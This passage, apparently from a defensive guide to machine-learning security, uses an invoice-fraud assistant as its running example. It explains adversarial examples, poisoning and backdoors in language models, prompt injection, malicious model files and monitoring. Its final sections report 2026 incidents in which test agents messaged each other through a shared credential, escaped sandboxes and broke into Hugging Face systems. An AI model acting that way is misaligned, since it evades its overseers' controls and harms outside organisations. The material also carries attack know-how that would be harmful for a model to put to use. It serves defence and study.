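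*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used this reasoning to explain why image classifiers make confident mistakes on pictures that people can read easily. Neural networks pass an input through layers of weighted sums. They are not linear as a whole, but their designers make them behave almost linearly because that makes them easier to train. An attacker can calculate whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the network's error, then change every pixel by a small step in that direction. The researchers tried this on handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and steps of 0.25. A network of a kind that misclassified about 1 per cent of ordinary digits misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered ones, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent.

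Linearity may not be the whole explanation. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial data set and proved a bound, for every type of model on that data, that links the error rate to the average distance from an input to the nearest mistake. Switching to another type of model would therefore make small changes to an input less dangerous only if the new model also made fewer ordinary errors. The proof does not cover real data such as invoices.

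Before training, the team can list the features that a sender controls and estimate how far he can move each one. Only those features count toward the sum. If 950 of the 1,000 features come from the company's own records, such as a supplier's payment history, a fraudulent sender can shift the score by at most 50 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.25. This limit is guaranteed for a linear model, so an invoice that scores above 0.25 stays blocked.

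Large neural networks have no such simple sum. Text is also harder to protect than pictures, because a fraudster doesn't need to keep his changes small. He can rewrite the whole invoice as long as it still directs payment to his account. The most reliable features are therefore the ones he has to keep, such as the account number.

### Attacks that transfer between models

The fraudster needs the signs of the weights to choose the direction of each change. He can often get them from a different model. Goodfellow et al. point out that models with different designs and training data often misclassify the same adversarial example.

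The linear case shows why. Suppose the fraudster works out his changes on a substitute model, and 800 of its 1,000 weights have the same sign as the company's. On the company's model, 800 changes each lower the score by 0.005, and the other 200 each raise it by 0.005. The score falls by 3 instead of 5, which is still enough to pass many invoices.

The NCSC is cautious about revealing a public parent model because an adapted model keeps many of its parent's properties. But adaptation saves money, training time and carbon emissions. The invoice team can weigh these savings against the security risk early, because it knows from the start whether outsiders can download the parent.

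### The price of adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss J (a measure of error) as small as possible. Adversarial training looks for parameters that keep the loss small even after an attacker has altered each input:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over η of J(θ, x + η, y) ], where |ηᵢ| ≤ e for every feature

The inner maximum is the attack, with η as the list of changes and *y* as the correct label, and the outer minimum is the training. For a linear model, the inner problem has the exact solution derived above, so training has to balance how useful each weight is against how much it helps an attacker. For a neural network, nobody has an exact solution, so the training program approximates one by attacking the current model at each step. This takes extra computing time, and the model learns to resist only the kinds of change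 used in those attacks.

In the experiment with handwritten digits, the method cut the network's error on altered images from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. It also reduced transfer between networks. Examples made for the original network still fooled the new one 19.6 per cent of the time, and examples made for the new network fooled the original 40.9 per cent of the time. Mixing random noise into the training images barely helped, leaving the error at 86 per cent or more.

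Adversarial training also slightly improved ordinary accuracy on the digits, but it clearly lowers ordinary accuracy on harder pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended image classifiers, published from 2018 to 2024, with undefended ones. The table covers 166 of the defended classifiers. "Clean" accuracy is accuracy on unaltered pictures, and "robust" accuracy is accuracy under a standard set of four attacks. The attacks could change each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, by up to 8 in the two CIFAR collections of small photographs and by up to 4 in ImageNet, a larger collection.

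| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defended models | 98 | 38 | 30 |
| Average clean accuracy | 87.5% | 66.6% | 73.1% |
| Average robust accuracy | 53.4% | 32.1% | 46.7% |
| Clean accuracy lost against the best undefended model | 12.0 points | 29.5 points | 17.9 points |
| Clean accuracy lost against an undefended model of the same design | 7.9 points | 14.0 points | 8.5 points |

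The comparison with the best undefended model exaggerates how much defenses reduce performance, because that model may have a better design or more training data. The last row gives a fairer comparison, although exact matches were available for only 41 of the CIFAR-10 models and 10 of the CIFAR-100 models.

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the comparison correctly classifies 93.6 per cent of clean pictures and 75.28 per cent of attacked ones. The best undefended model correctly classifies 99.5 per cent of clean pictures, so the defended model makes about 13 times as many mistakes on them. For a company that handles 10,000 invoices a month, a loss of six percentage points in accuracy would mean about 600 more mistakes a month for clerks to correct.

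Larger models would probably improve robustness only slowly. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached 74 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and predicted from the trend that progress would level off near 90 per cent. From a small trial, they estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90 per cent, because some attacks change a picture so much that its original label no longer fits. The last ten points may therefore reflect a fault in the test, but the gap between 74 and 90 per cent is a weakness of the models.

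### How planted examples become behaviour

Poisoning works because training fits the model's parameters to false examples in the same way as true ones.

The linear model shows how a backdoor works. Suppose it has a feature *t* that equals 1 if an invoice contains some odd phrase and 0 otherwise. The fraudster plants invoices that contain the phrase and are labelled "genuine". Each training step changes the weight of *t* in proportion to the model's error multiplied by *t*. Since *t* is 0 in every legitimate invoice, those invoices don't change this weight, however many there are. The planted invoices steadily lower it, until the phrase alone is enough to bring a fraudulent invoice's score below zero.

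An ordinary accuracy test also does not reveal the backdoor. The test invoices do not contain the phrase, so *t* is 0 and its weight adds nothing to their scores. Apart from small side effects on other weights, the poisoned model gives the same answers as a clean one. Even if 5 of 10,000 test invoices happened to contain the phrase, the backdoor could lower accuracy by at most 0.05 percentage points.

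In this simple case, the number of planted examples matters more than their share of the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in language models. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Most of the larger models were trained on far more text than the smaller ones, following the usual practice of about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. The researchers planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training text to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

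The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, although these made up 0.0035 per cent of the tokens for the smallest model and only 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The researchers measured how unpredictable the output became. An increase of 50 on their scale means noticeably damaged text, and the poisoned models exceeded 200 after the trigger but wrote normally without it. The number of planted examples also mattered most when the team fine-tuned finished models (trained them further on a smaller set) and increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

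Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the output from English to German.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poisoning could produce a more dangerous behaviour, issuing an attacker's command, in a finished agent. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of a general text collection, trained models of three sizes on it, and then gave each model three further stages of clean training to make it an agent that types commands on a computer. They counted an attack as successful if the agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts. When the trigger was ordinary-looking text in the user's request, the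 attack succeeded on 13.1 per cent of prompts for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9 per cent for the one with 1.7 billion and 92.7 per cent for the one with 4 billion. When the trigger was a rare string in material that the agent had to read, the rate for the largest model was only 10.5 per cent.

General ability tests did not reveal the poisoning here either. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 per cent, against 58.3 per cent for an unpoisoned one. But this attack needed far more planted documents than the gibberish attack did. With 2,500 of them, ten times the number that sufficed for Souly and colleagues, the largest model issued the command on only 1.4 per cent of prompts containing the rare string, in a single training run. The near-constant number of documents therefore does not mean that 250 is a universal threshold.

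Researchers also disagree about whether larger models are more at risk. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted text that favoured one company over a rival, then trained the models to follow instructions. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 per cent of the bias, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15 per cent. One possible reason for the difference is that a bias without a trigger affects everyday answers, where clean training can correct it. Clean training can't correct a backdoor in the same way because clean examples never trigger it.

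Small trials are also an uncertain guide because the damage from corrupted text depends on both the model's size and how far training has progressed, according to *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026). The paper measures general language quality and does not cover backdoors.

The invoice team can determine in advance how many training examples an outsider could supply. A rule that limits outsiders to 0.1 per cent of the data still allows 1,000 planted invoices in a file of a million. Limiting the number of invoices from each supplier is safer, though it discards useful examples from the busiest suppliers. A filter can also let many planted examples through. If it catches 99 per cent of 25,000 planted documents, 250 remain, and it will probably remove some legitimate ones too.

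### What a model's answers reveal

Models usually fit their training examples more closely than new ones. Membership inference exploits this difference. Suppose a model assigns the correct verdict an average probability of 0.98 on invoices from its training file and 0.90 on similar invoices it has never processed. Someone who holds a copy of a competitor's invoice can submit it and guess that it was in the training file if the probability is above 0.95. Many guesses will be wrong, but a correct one shows that the competitor supplies the company. For a model trained on cancer patients' scans, a correct guess could show that a particular person had cancer.

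Membership inference, an attack that tests whether a record was in the training data, works better the more a model's performance on its training data exceeds its performance on new examples. According to the NCSC, a model with more capacity than its data set needs is more likely to memorise training data. Before training, the team can compare the planned number of parameters with the number of examples, and ask whether knowing that a record is in the data set would reveal a secret.

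Model extraction copies a model using its answers to queries. If an attacker can set the linear detector's features freely and see exact scores, an input of all zeros gives him *b*. Setting one feature to 1 and the rest to 0 then changes the score by that feature's weight, so he needs 1,001 queries for 1,000 features. A neural network's parameters can rarely be recovered this easily, but an attacker can still train a substitute on his queries and the network's answers. He can then develop evasion attacks on the substitute without the company noticing.

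Less detailed answers slow all of this down. A reply of "accepted" or "on hold" carries at most one bit of information, so an attacker would need at least about 10,000 replies to learn 1,000 weights with 10 bits of precision each. At ten invoices a day from one address, that would take nearly three years, though an attacker with many addresses could be much quicker. The NCSC recommends giving each type of user only the detail they need, rounding numbers where possible and limiting the rate of queries. It acknowledges that some attacks work even when the system returns only its decision. Withholding detail also harms honest users, since a supplier who learns only that his invoice is "on hold" cannot correct the mistake that caused it.

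Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single record, whatever questions they ask. Let *M* be a training procedure that involves some randomness, *D* a training set, and *D′* the same set with one record replaced. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible models,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Differential privacy resembles the definition of confidentiality in STRIDE-AI. Both compare a model with one trained after replacing an entry in the training data. Differential privacy allows the two models to differ by a small, stated amount, and a designer can guarantee this limit by choosing a suitable training procedure. The usual procedure limits how far any single record can move the parameters and adds random noise to each step.

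The strength of the guarantee depends on ε. If δ is zero and an attacker starts with even odds on which of two records was in the training set, studying the model can raise his confidence to at most exp(ε) / (1 + exp(ε)). That limit is 52 per cent for ε = 0.1, 73 per cent for ε = 1 and 99 per cent for ε = 5. A supplier's claim that a model is "differentially private" therefore means little unless it gives the values of ε and δ.

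The team must also decide what counts as one record. If the guarantee covers single invoices at ε = 0.1 and a supplier has 40 invoices in the file, the guarantee for the supplier as a whole weakens to ε = 4, or 98 per cent.

Differential privacy adds noise, which distorts small counts proportionally more than large ones. The NCSC describes it as protecting people "without affecting the dataset's overall statistical integrity", which is reasonable for large totals. Suppose the company publishes its number of fraudulent invoices with ε = 0.1. A standard method adds noise with an average size of 1/ε, which is 10. An error of 10 hardly matters in a count of 10,000 but makes a count of 20 useless. Adding noise during training has a similar effect. The model keeps the common patterns but tends to lose the rare ones, which may include the frauds the company wants to catch.

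### Instructions and data in the same text

Because the invoice assistant is a language model, it is also vulnerable to instructions written in an invoice. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, given all the tokens before it. When an invoice arrives, a program joins the company's instructions and the text of the PDF into one sequence, and the same parameters process all of it. Training makes the model more likely to follow the company's instructions than any in the supplier's PDF, but nothing in the calculation guarantees that it will.

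Programmers often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is a language for giving commands to a database. If a program pastes a visitor's text straight into a command, a visitor who types SQL can change what the command does. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database treats the text as a value, whatever it contains.

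In December 2025, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two is dangerous. SQL injection can be fixed because a database handles commands and values differently, he writes, whereas a language model has "only ever 'next token'". Developers can train a model to give instructions priority, mark the parts that are data, or try to detect attacks, but all of these add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixed, and that people who expect a complete fix will build systems that depend on one.

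He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its special powers on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can usually fix such a program, but he argues that with a language model they can only make the trick less likely and less harmful.

He makes his claim about the future more tentatively than his claim about the present, because researchers might yet design a model that keeps instructions and data apart. But his practical advice does not depend on the forecast, because a defence that works most of the time is weak against someone who can keep trying. If a model resists 99 per cent of injected instructions and each attempt is independent, a fraudster who sends 300 invoices has a 95 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

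The history of SQL injection also supports his warning. Attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after they were first described, because companies had built databases into their websites before learning to protect them. He fears the same will happen with language models.

Prompt injection gets worse as a system takes in more untrusted text and has more powerful tools, and a designer can list both before choosing a model. David C suggests assuming that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use. He also advises against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Marking the supplier's text as data takes little effort and can make attacks harder. Controls outside the model offer stronger protection, but they make the system less useful, as the NCSC acknowledges.

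### When users help to train the model

The NCSC uses the term "continual learning" whenever data collected in operation affects a model's behaviour, so the monthly retraining of the invoice assistant qualifies. Continual learning helps a model keep up with new kinds of fraud and makes it harder to attack, because it keeps changing. It also lets users partly influence the rules that the model applies to them.

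Suppose the company holds back any invoice for more than three times a supplier's usual amount. After each accepted invoice, the system updates the usual amount *m* with the new amount *a*:

new m = 0.9m + 0.1a

A dishonest supplier who usually charges £100 sends an invoice for exactly £300. The system accepts it, and *m* rises to 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 300 = £120. His next invoice can be for £360. Each invoice at the limit multiplies *m* by 1.2, so after ten invoices he has raised the usual amount to about £619 and the limit to about £1,858 without breaking any rule or altering any file.

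A learned model can drift in the same way, though the drift is harder to calculate. The NCSC's example of poisoning is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter in 2016 and soon began posting abuse. Because retraining can also undo correct behaviour, the NCSC advises teams to treat each updated model as new, test it as thoroughly as the original and keep earlier versions to return to.

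It suggests raising an alarm when a model differs too much from the original or from the previous update. An alarm set at a 25 per cent change from the previous update would never go off for the supplier who gains 20 per cent each time. An alarm based on the original would go off at his second invoice, when *m* reaches £144, but it would also go off when honest suppliers raised their prices over the years. Someone would have to investigate those alarms and occasionally approve a new starting point. A company could also switch off learning altogether, but the model would gradually become outdated.

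### Choices that the designer controls

The NCSC recommends starting with simple models whose workings people can understand, and moving to neural networks only if the requirements justify it. An oversized model memorises more data, has room for hidden malware, and may behave unpredictably on inputs unlike its training examples. Developers can shrink a finished network by removing parameters, but this can reduce its performance and has mostly been tried in academic research.

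However, a smaller model is not always safer. Goodfellow and colleagues needed a larger network, with 1,600 units in each layer instead of 240, to get the best results from adversarial training. They also point out that a shallow linear model cannot give steady answers around each training example and still separate the examples, whereas a deep network at least has the capacity to do both. The conflicting results on poisoning give no general reason to prefer either size. A team should therefore include resistance to attack in its requirements before it looks for the smallest model that meets them.

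The invoice team could also use the language model only to read the PDF and extract the amount, dates and account number. A small linear model would then calculate the fraud score, mostly from the company's own payment records. Hidden instructions in the PDF could still falsify an extracted amount, but they could not set the score directly. Training the small model from scratch would take little compute, so it would not need to inherit anything from a public parent model.

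Most companies can't train a language model from scratch, so they build on an existing one, either public or behind a commercial service. A model behind a commercial service is harder to copy than a public one, but the NCSC warns that attacks designed for the service's base model can also work on its customers' systems. In both cases, the company inherits any backdoor that survived training, and its accuracy tests will probably miss it.

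The team can choose how much detail each reader sees. Clerks need the fraud score and the reasons for it to judge the proposal. Senders need to know that the invoice has arrived, and later whether the company will pay. Sending them the decision once a day, without a score, would slow down a fraudster who is testing different wordings, but honest suppliers would have to telephone for an explanation.

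Finally, the team can decide how much of the task needs ML. David C writes that a system that cannot tolerate the risk left after all precautions may be a poor use for a language model. The payment tool's check of account numbers needs no learning, so it has no weights for a fraudster to exploit. It is much harder to write rules that recognise an unusual invoice among thousands of suppliers, so a model may be worth using there despite its weaknesses. A company that receives 30 invoices a month from the same dozen suppliers could manage with the register and a careful clerk.

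## Which weaknesses lie in the data, tools and environments around the model?

The invoice team can choose its algorithm carefully and still end up with a compromised system, because people it doesn't know collected the public training examples, trained the base model and wrote the libraries that load it. At each step of the workflow, the team relies on something it has not checked. A design decision can often remove that reliance, or at least limit the damage if the unchecked part turns out to be unsafe.

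### Data collected from the web

Suppose the team wants more examples of fraud than its own mailboxes contain and finds a public collection of scanned invoices. Large image collections are often just lists of web addresses, each with a caption or label, because storing the images would be expensive and copying them can raise privacy and copyright problems. Users download the images themselves, perhaps years after the maintainer compiled the list, and trust that every address still leads to the same image.

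Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, tested whether an attacker could tamper with ten collections of training data. Website owners lease their domain names, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can take over the name and put new pictures at the old addresses. At 2023 prices, an attacker could control at least 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its 408 million or so captioned images, for under $60 a year. For $1,000 the share rose to at least 0.05 per cent. Older collections had a larger share of expired domains, but even COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day of its release, because its makers had spent nearly a year gathering the addresses and some domains had already expired.

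Poisoning a very small share of the training data can be enough to attack a model. The researchers trained an image model on a private copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025 per cent, without changing any captions. Attacks meant to make the model misclassify a chosen image succeeded 60 per cent of the time, and those meant to make a safety filter reject a chosen image succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time.

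To find out whether anyone still downloaded these collections, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each and logged the requests, without serving any pictures. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also searched two of the collections for signs that someone had already tried the attack, and found none.

Their other attack doesn't require buying anything. Wikipedia publishes a copy of all its articles twice a month, and many language models are trained on these copies. Editors soon reverse most vandalism, but a false edit made just before an article is copied stays in that copy permanently. Attackers can time their edits because the articles are copied in a predictable order. From public edit records, the researchers estimated that an attacker could get false text into the copies of 6.5 per cent of English articles. The median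 for the other languages they studied was 8.2 per cent. In practice Wikipedia would block many of the accounts involved, so a real attack would probably affect fewer articles.

The remedy for changed pictures is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Even a small change to the file almost always produces a different fingerprint. If the maintainer publishes a hash for every picture, the user's download program can discard any picture that no longer matches its hash. Six of the ten collections have since adopted hashes, and the researchers added a hash-checking option to the download tool that made about three-quarters of the requests they logged. However, three large collections that appeared after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

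One reason may be that checking hashes discards a lot of data. Of the 3.3 million images in a collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites had resized or re-encoded many of the others. A strict check would therefore discard 1.8 million available images to stop an attack that nobody has been caught using. More tolerant fingerprints would keep the resized and re-encoded images, but an attacker can design an image to match such a fingerprint.

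The researchers proposed holding back each copy of Wikipedia for a day and applying the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. They estimated that this would catch about 90 per cent of vandalism, compared with 50 per cent for a five-minute wait. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness.

The invoice team's collection is small enough to store, so the team can download the files once, have someone review them, and train only on that saved copy. It then doesn't have to trust whoever later owns the web addresses, though a fake that was in the collection from the start would still be there.

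### Labels and changes to the training file

Next the team pays people to label the examples. The NCSC advises vetting labellers according to the harm that wrong labels could do. If vetting isn't feasible, it suggests limiting each labeller's influence, for instance by dividing the data so that no labeller has access to all of it.

If 20 labellers split 10,000 invoices equally, each labels 500. One dishonest labeller could corrupt at most 5 per cent of the file, but 500 examples may be plenty for a backdoor, since Souly and colleagues created one with 250 documents in a different setting.

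Having several people label each invoice gives stronger protection. Suppose the team assigns three randomly chosen labellers to each invoice and accepts the majority verdict. One dishonest labeller can no longer change a verdict on which the other two agree. Two who conspire would both receive a given invoice with probability (3 × 2) / (20 × 19), or about 1.6 per cent, so they would control about 158 invoices instead of 1,000. Voting triples the amount of labelling, and it does not correct a mistake that most of the labellers share, such as treating every foreign bank account as suspicious.

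After that, the clerks add corrections to the file every month. The NCSC points out that this makes malicious changes hard to distinguish from legitimate updates. It recommends version control, which is software that records who changed what and when, lets a colleague review a change before it takes effect, and can restore an earlier version.

If the team discovers in October that someone stole a clerk's password in June, it needs the training data as it stood in May. It also needs to know which models it has trained since then, so the NCSC advises recording the training data with each model, along with a hash or digital signature of the model. People who can edit the current data must not be able to change the old versions, or the thief could alter both. Keeping old versions can conflict with a duty to delete personal data, because a record deleted from the current version remains in earlier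 ones. The team therefore has to decide in advance how long to keep each version.

### Why opening a model file can run a program

While a model is in use, it exists as objects in a computer's memory. Serialisation saves those objects as a file, and loading the file rebuilds them. Many Python programs use a format called pickle, which stores instructions for the rebuilding. An attacker can add other instructions to the file, for example to copy passwords or download another program. Python follows them as it loads the file, so the harm is done before the model processes any input.

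Other formats describe the model as data. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, compared how five popular software frameworks save and load models. Some of the options are:

| Way of saving | What the file contains | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle, whole model | Instructions for rebuilding Python objects | Everything in the file |
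| PyTorch, weights only | The model's learned numbers | The code for the model's structure, which comes from elsewhere |
| Keras in "safe mode" | A description of the structure, plus the numbers | The checks that Keras makes while turning the description into a working model |
| Skops | A similar description, with unfamiliar parts listed for approval | The software's checks and the user's own judgement |
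| ONNX | A calculation built from a limited set of operations | The software that carries out the operations |

Keras and Skops are both presented as safer than pickle for loading a complete model. Researchers read the source code of both and found six previously unknown vulnerabilities, three in each. All six let a malicious file run an attacker's code during loading. In most cases, the file named a piece of Python code, and the loading software used it without properly checking whether it belonged in a model. A file that looks like harmless data can therefore have the same effect as a program if the software that reads it lets the file determine which code runs.

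The makers fixed all six flaws, though one of the Keras flaws bypassed the fix for another. Google's security team told the researchers that it would no longer treat Keras's safe mode as a security boundary, commenting that "loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code." Fixes also reach users slowly. Keras versions from 2023 still had more downloads than most newer releases.

Scanning did not reliably detect files that exploited these vulnerabilities. Hugging Face, a website where people publish models and datasets, scans uploaded files and shows the results. With its permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded their six demonstration files several weeks after the vulnerabilities became public. The site labelled three "Unsafe" and two "Safe", and one scanner never finished checking the sixth. The two "Safe" files were in the Skops format, which none of the scanners supported,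 so a label such as "not checked" would have been more accurate. The site also labelled harmless Keras models "Unsafe" when they contained a small piece of custom code, which could teach users to ignore the warning.

Reassuring names affect how comfortable people feel running code. The researchers showed 53 practitioners short programs for loading a shared model and asked how comfortable they would be running them. The average rating was 4.5 out of 10 with Keras's safe mode off and 7.8 with it on, and the number of people who worried about hidden code fell from 44 to 8. The sample was small and came from social media and personal contacts, but the difference is large.

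Safer formats reduce the danger but are less flexible. ONNX permits only a limited set of operations, which makes hidden code unlikely. However, it suits finished models better than ones that need further training, and the invoice team retrains every month. A weights-only file is a reasonable choice for the team if it takes the code for the model's structure from a library it already uses. The team gains very little safety if it copies that code from the stranger who supplied the weights.

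### Watching a model while it loads

A different approach is to ignore the format and monitor what the computer does. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that models built with the same framework interact with the computer in very similar ways. Loading a model involves reading certain files and reserving memory, but gives no reason to contact a remote server or open a private key.

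Their tool, RE-MOAT, intercepts a program's requests to the operating system and compares them with a list of expected actions. It uses a separate list for each framework and each phase, such as loading a model or using it to make predictions. The researchers built the lists by running about 1,600 models and checking each new kind of action by hand. The lists are short, with 4 to 21 entries each.

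The researchers then loaded 77,974 models from Hugging Face. RE-MOAT flagged 23, about one in 3,400, and manual inspection confirmed that all 23 were malicious. Some ran commands on the computer, and some gave an outsider remote control of it. The tool also caught all 31 demonstration attacks the researchers tried, although it had no rules written for them.

RE-MOAT's lack of false alarms is impressive, but nobody inspected the 77,951 models that passed, so the number of missed attacks is unknown. The test also left out more than 10,000 files, mainly because they needed additional software, and models with unusual software requirements might be more likely to behave unusually. RE-MOAT made no mistakes on a smaller collection of 334 models under the researchers' own definition of a malicious model, but it missed 21 of the 80 that were malicious under the definition in earlier work. Most of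 those 21 only printed a message, so calling them harmless is defensible.

The researchers acknowledge that RE-MOAT has no protection against a model that detects the monitoring and behaves well until the monitoring stops. RE-MOAT also checks only for harm to the computer. A monitor of this kind would miss a backdoor that makes the assistant approve a fraudster's invoices, because the backdoor involves only ordinary arithmetic.

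The sensible precaution for the invoice team is to first open a downloaded model on a machine with no passwords, company data or network connection, and record what the model does. If nothing looks wrong, the team can save the weights in a restricted format and use only that copy from then on.

### What signatures and parts lists can prove

After the team accepts a copy of the model, it needs a way to tell if someone has swapped it. A published hash reveals a change only if the hash is also safe from tampering. If the model and its hash are on the same website, someone who breaks in can replace both. A digital signature solves this problem because the publisher creates it with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. An intruder who changes the file invalidates the signature and cannot make a new one without the secret key.

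A valid signature proves who signed a file and that the file hasn't changed since, but not that the file was trustworthy when it was signed. The NCSC cites researchers who altered a language model to give false answers and uploaded it to a public site disguised as a popular model. They could have signed it with their own key, and a user who didn't check whose key it was would have accepted the signature. The team therefore has to find out which key belongs to the real publisher. Even then, an honest publisher may sign a model that carries a backdoor from poisoned training data.

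A bill of materials lists a system's components. For a machine learning system, it includes datasets and models as well as software. It is most useful when someone announces a new vulnerability. If the vulnerability is in a version of Keras, a company with twenty ML systems can search its lists for that version instead of asking each team what it installed.

The completeness of such a list depends on the people and programs that compile it. It may name the invoice assistant's base model but omit the model's training data, because the publisher never disclosed it. The list also becomes outdated whenever somebody installs a library and forgets to regenerate the list. A team can avoid some of these problems by having its build software generate the list and block the deployment of any component missing from it.

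### How experiments become products

Many ML systems begin as an analyst's experiments in a notebook, a document that mixes code, notes and results. The invoice team's retraining job might have started with an analyst who copied some invoices to her laptop, pasted the password for the supplier register into the notebook and installed whatever libraries she needed. The results were good and the finance director wanted them by the end of the quarter, so an engineer set the notebook to run on a server every month.

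The experiment is now part of a payment system. The team's requirements forbid the assistant to change the supplier register, but nobody thought of the retraining job, which can change it using the pasted password. Anyone who can read the notebook can copy that password, and no one knows exactly which library versions the notebook uses. The NCSC warns that starting development in a less secure research environment can introduce vulnerabilities that are hard to remove before production.

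Engineers can prevent this by using the notebook only as a description of the job and writing the production version from reviewed code on a clean machine. They give that version its own account, which can only read the training file and save a model. Teams skip this because it delays the launch, but rewriting one notebook is much less work than finding every place where an old password is in use.

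Attackers also target analysts' laptops directly. By May 2026, researchers at the security firm HiddenLayer had found a fake copy of an OpenAI privacy tool on Hugging Face. It came with a script that appeared to be for loading the model but downloaded a program that steals information from Windows computers. Running the script on an office laptop could have exposed every password saved there, including those for production systems. A safer model format would not have helped, because the harmful code was in a separate script that victims chose to run. Short-lived passwords and a separate machine for testing downloads would have limited the damage.

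### When a test environment is not isolated

To learn what safeguards a release needs, developers of advanced models test whether the models can break into computers. They run the model as an agent in a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files, networks and services it can reach, and switch off the usual safeguards to measure its full ability. Testers rely on the sandbox being closed, but in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed cases in which it was not.

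OpenAI's agents needed to install software packages during their tasks, but OpenAI did not want them to contact the internet directly. It therefore ran a package service inside its research network, which many agents used with a shared credential. In a technical report, OpenAI says the agents found two unintended uses for the service. They could use the credential to leave messages for one another, and they could reach the internet through flaws in the service.

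The package service was a complicated program with connections on both sides of the sandbox boundary, so the sandbox was only as secure as that program. The assumption that agents could use the service only to get packages failed.

OpenAI had several chances to notice what the agents were doing. Agents in training were exchanging messages through the service in May, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the service crashed, investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, removed the shared credential from new work, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the requests agents could make. Testing resumed on 7 July.

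The next day agents began getting out through a different, previously unknown flaw in the same service. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems while searching for material to help with their test. They got in partly with users' passwords and keys exposed on the internet, including 14 in a public dataset. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face a day later.

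The repairs of early July closed the known routes, but the sandbox still depended on the package service. A stricter design would have copied the necessary packages into each sandbox beforehand and cut the connection, but this would have ruled out tests in which an agent has to find new software. OpenAI now says that security controls must be independent, so that if one fails, the others still work. Its plan includes stronger network and access restrictions across its research systems, regular automated security tests, and monitoring of the reasoning that agents write down as they work.

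Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked the outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so the account of May and June, when the warnings appeared, is largely OpenAI's own.

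Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real systems. This happened because someone had left the internet connection open in another organisation's test environment, so the models did not have to break through any barrier to get online. The models had been told that they had no internet access, which may have led them to treat real systems as part of the simulation. In one case, the invented target had the same name as a real website.

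Anthropic had relied on the environment's configuration and had few other safeguards if the configuration was wrong. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, the earliest incident took place in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure. Anthropic acknowledges that after evaluations it had generally reviewed only a sample of the records.

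It has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default, and someone verifies this before every evaluation. The only permitted connection is to the model itself.
- Before the real runs, the model tries to escape from the sandbox under close supervision, and has orders to stop and report if it succeeds.
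- The testers confirm that the task has a solution, because agents that face an impossible task often look for other ways to complete it.
- Instructions set limits ("You should not access the internet") instead of making claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access").
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the run if the model leaves the agreed scope.

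A claim about the environment becomes false when someone misconfigures it, so replacing the claim with an instruction, which remains valid, is an easy and useful change. For its own tests, Anthropic built a classifier that looks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access, blocks the action before it happens and alerts a person. It also moved its riskiest tests to stronger sandboxes.

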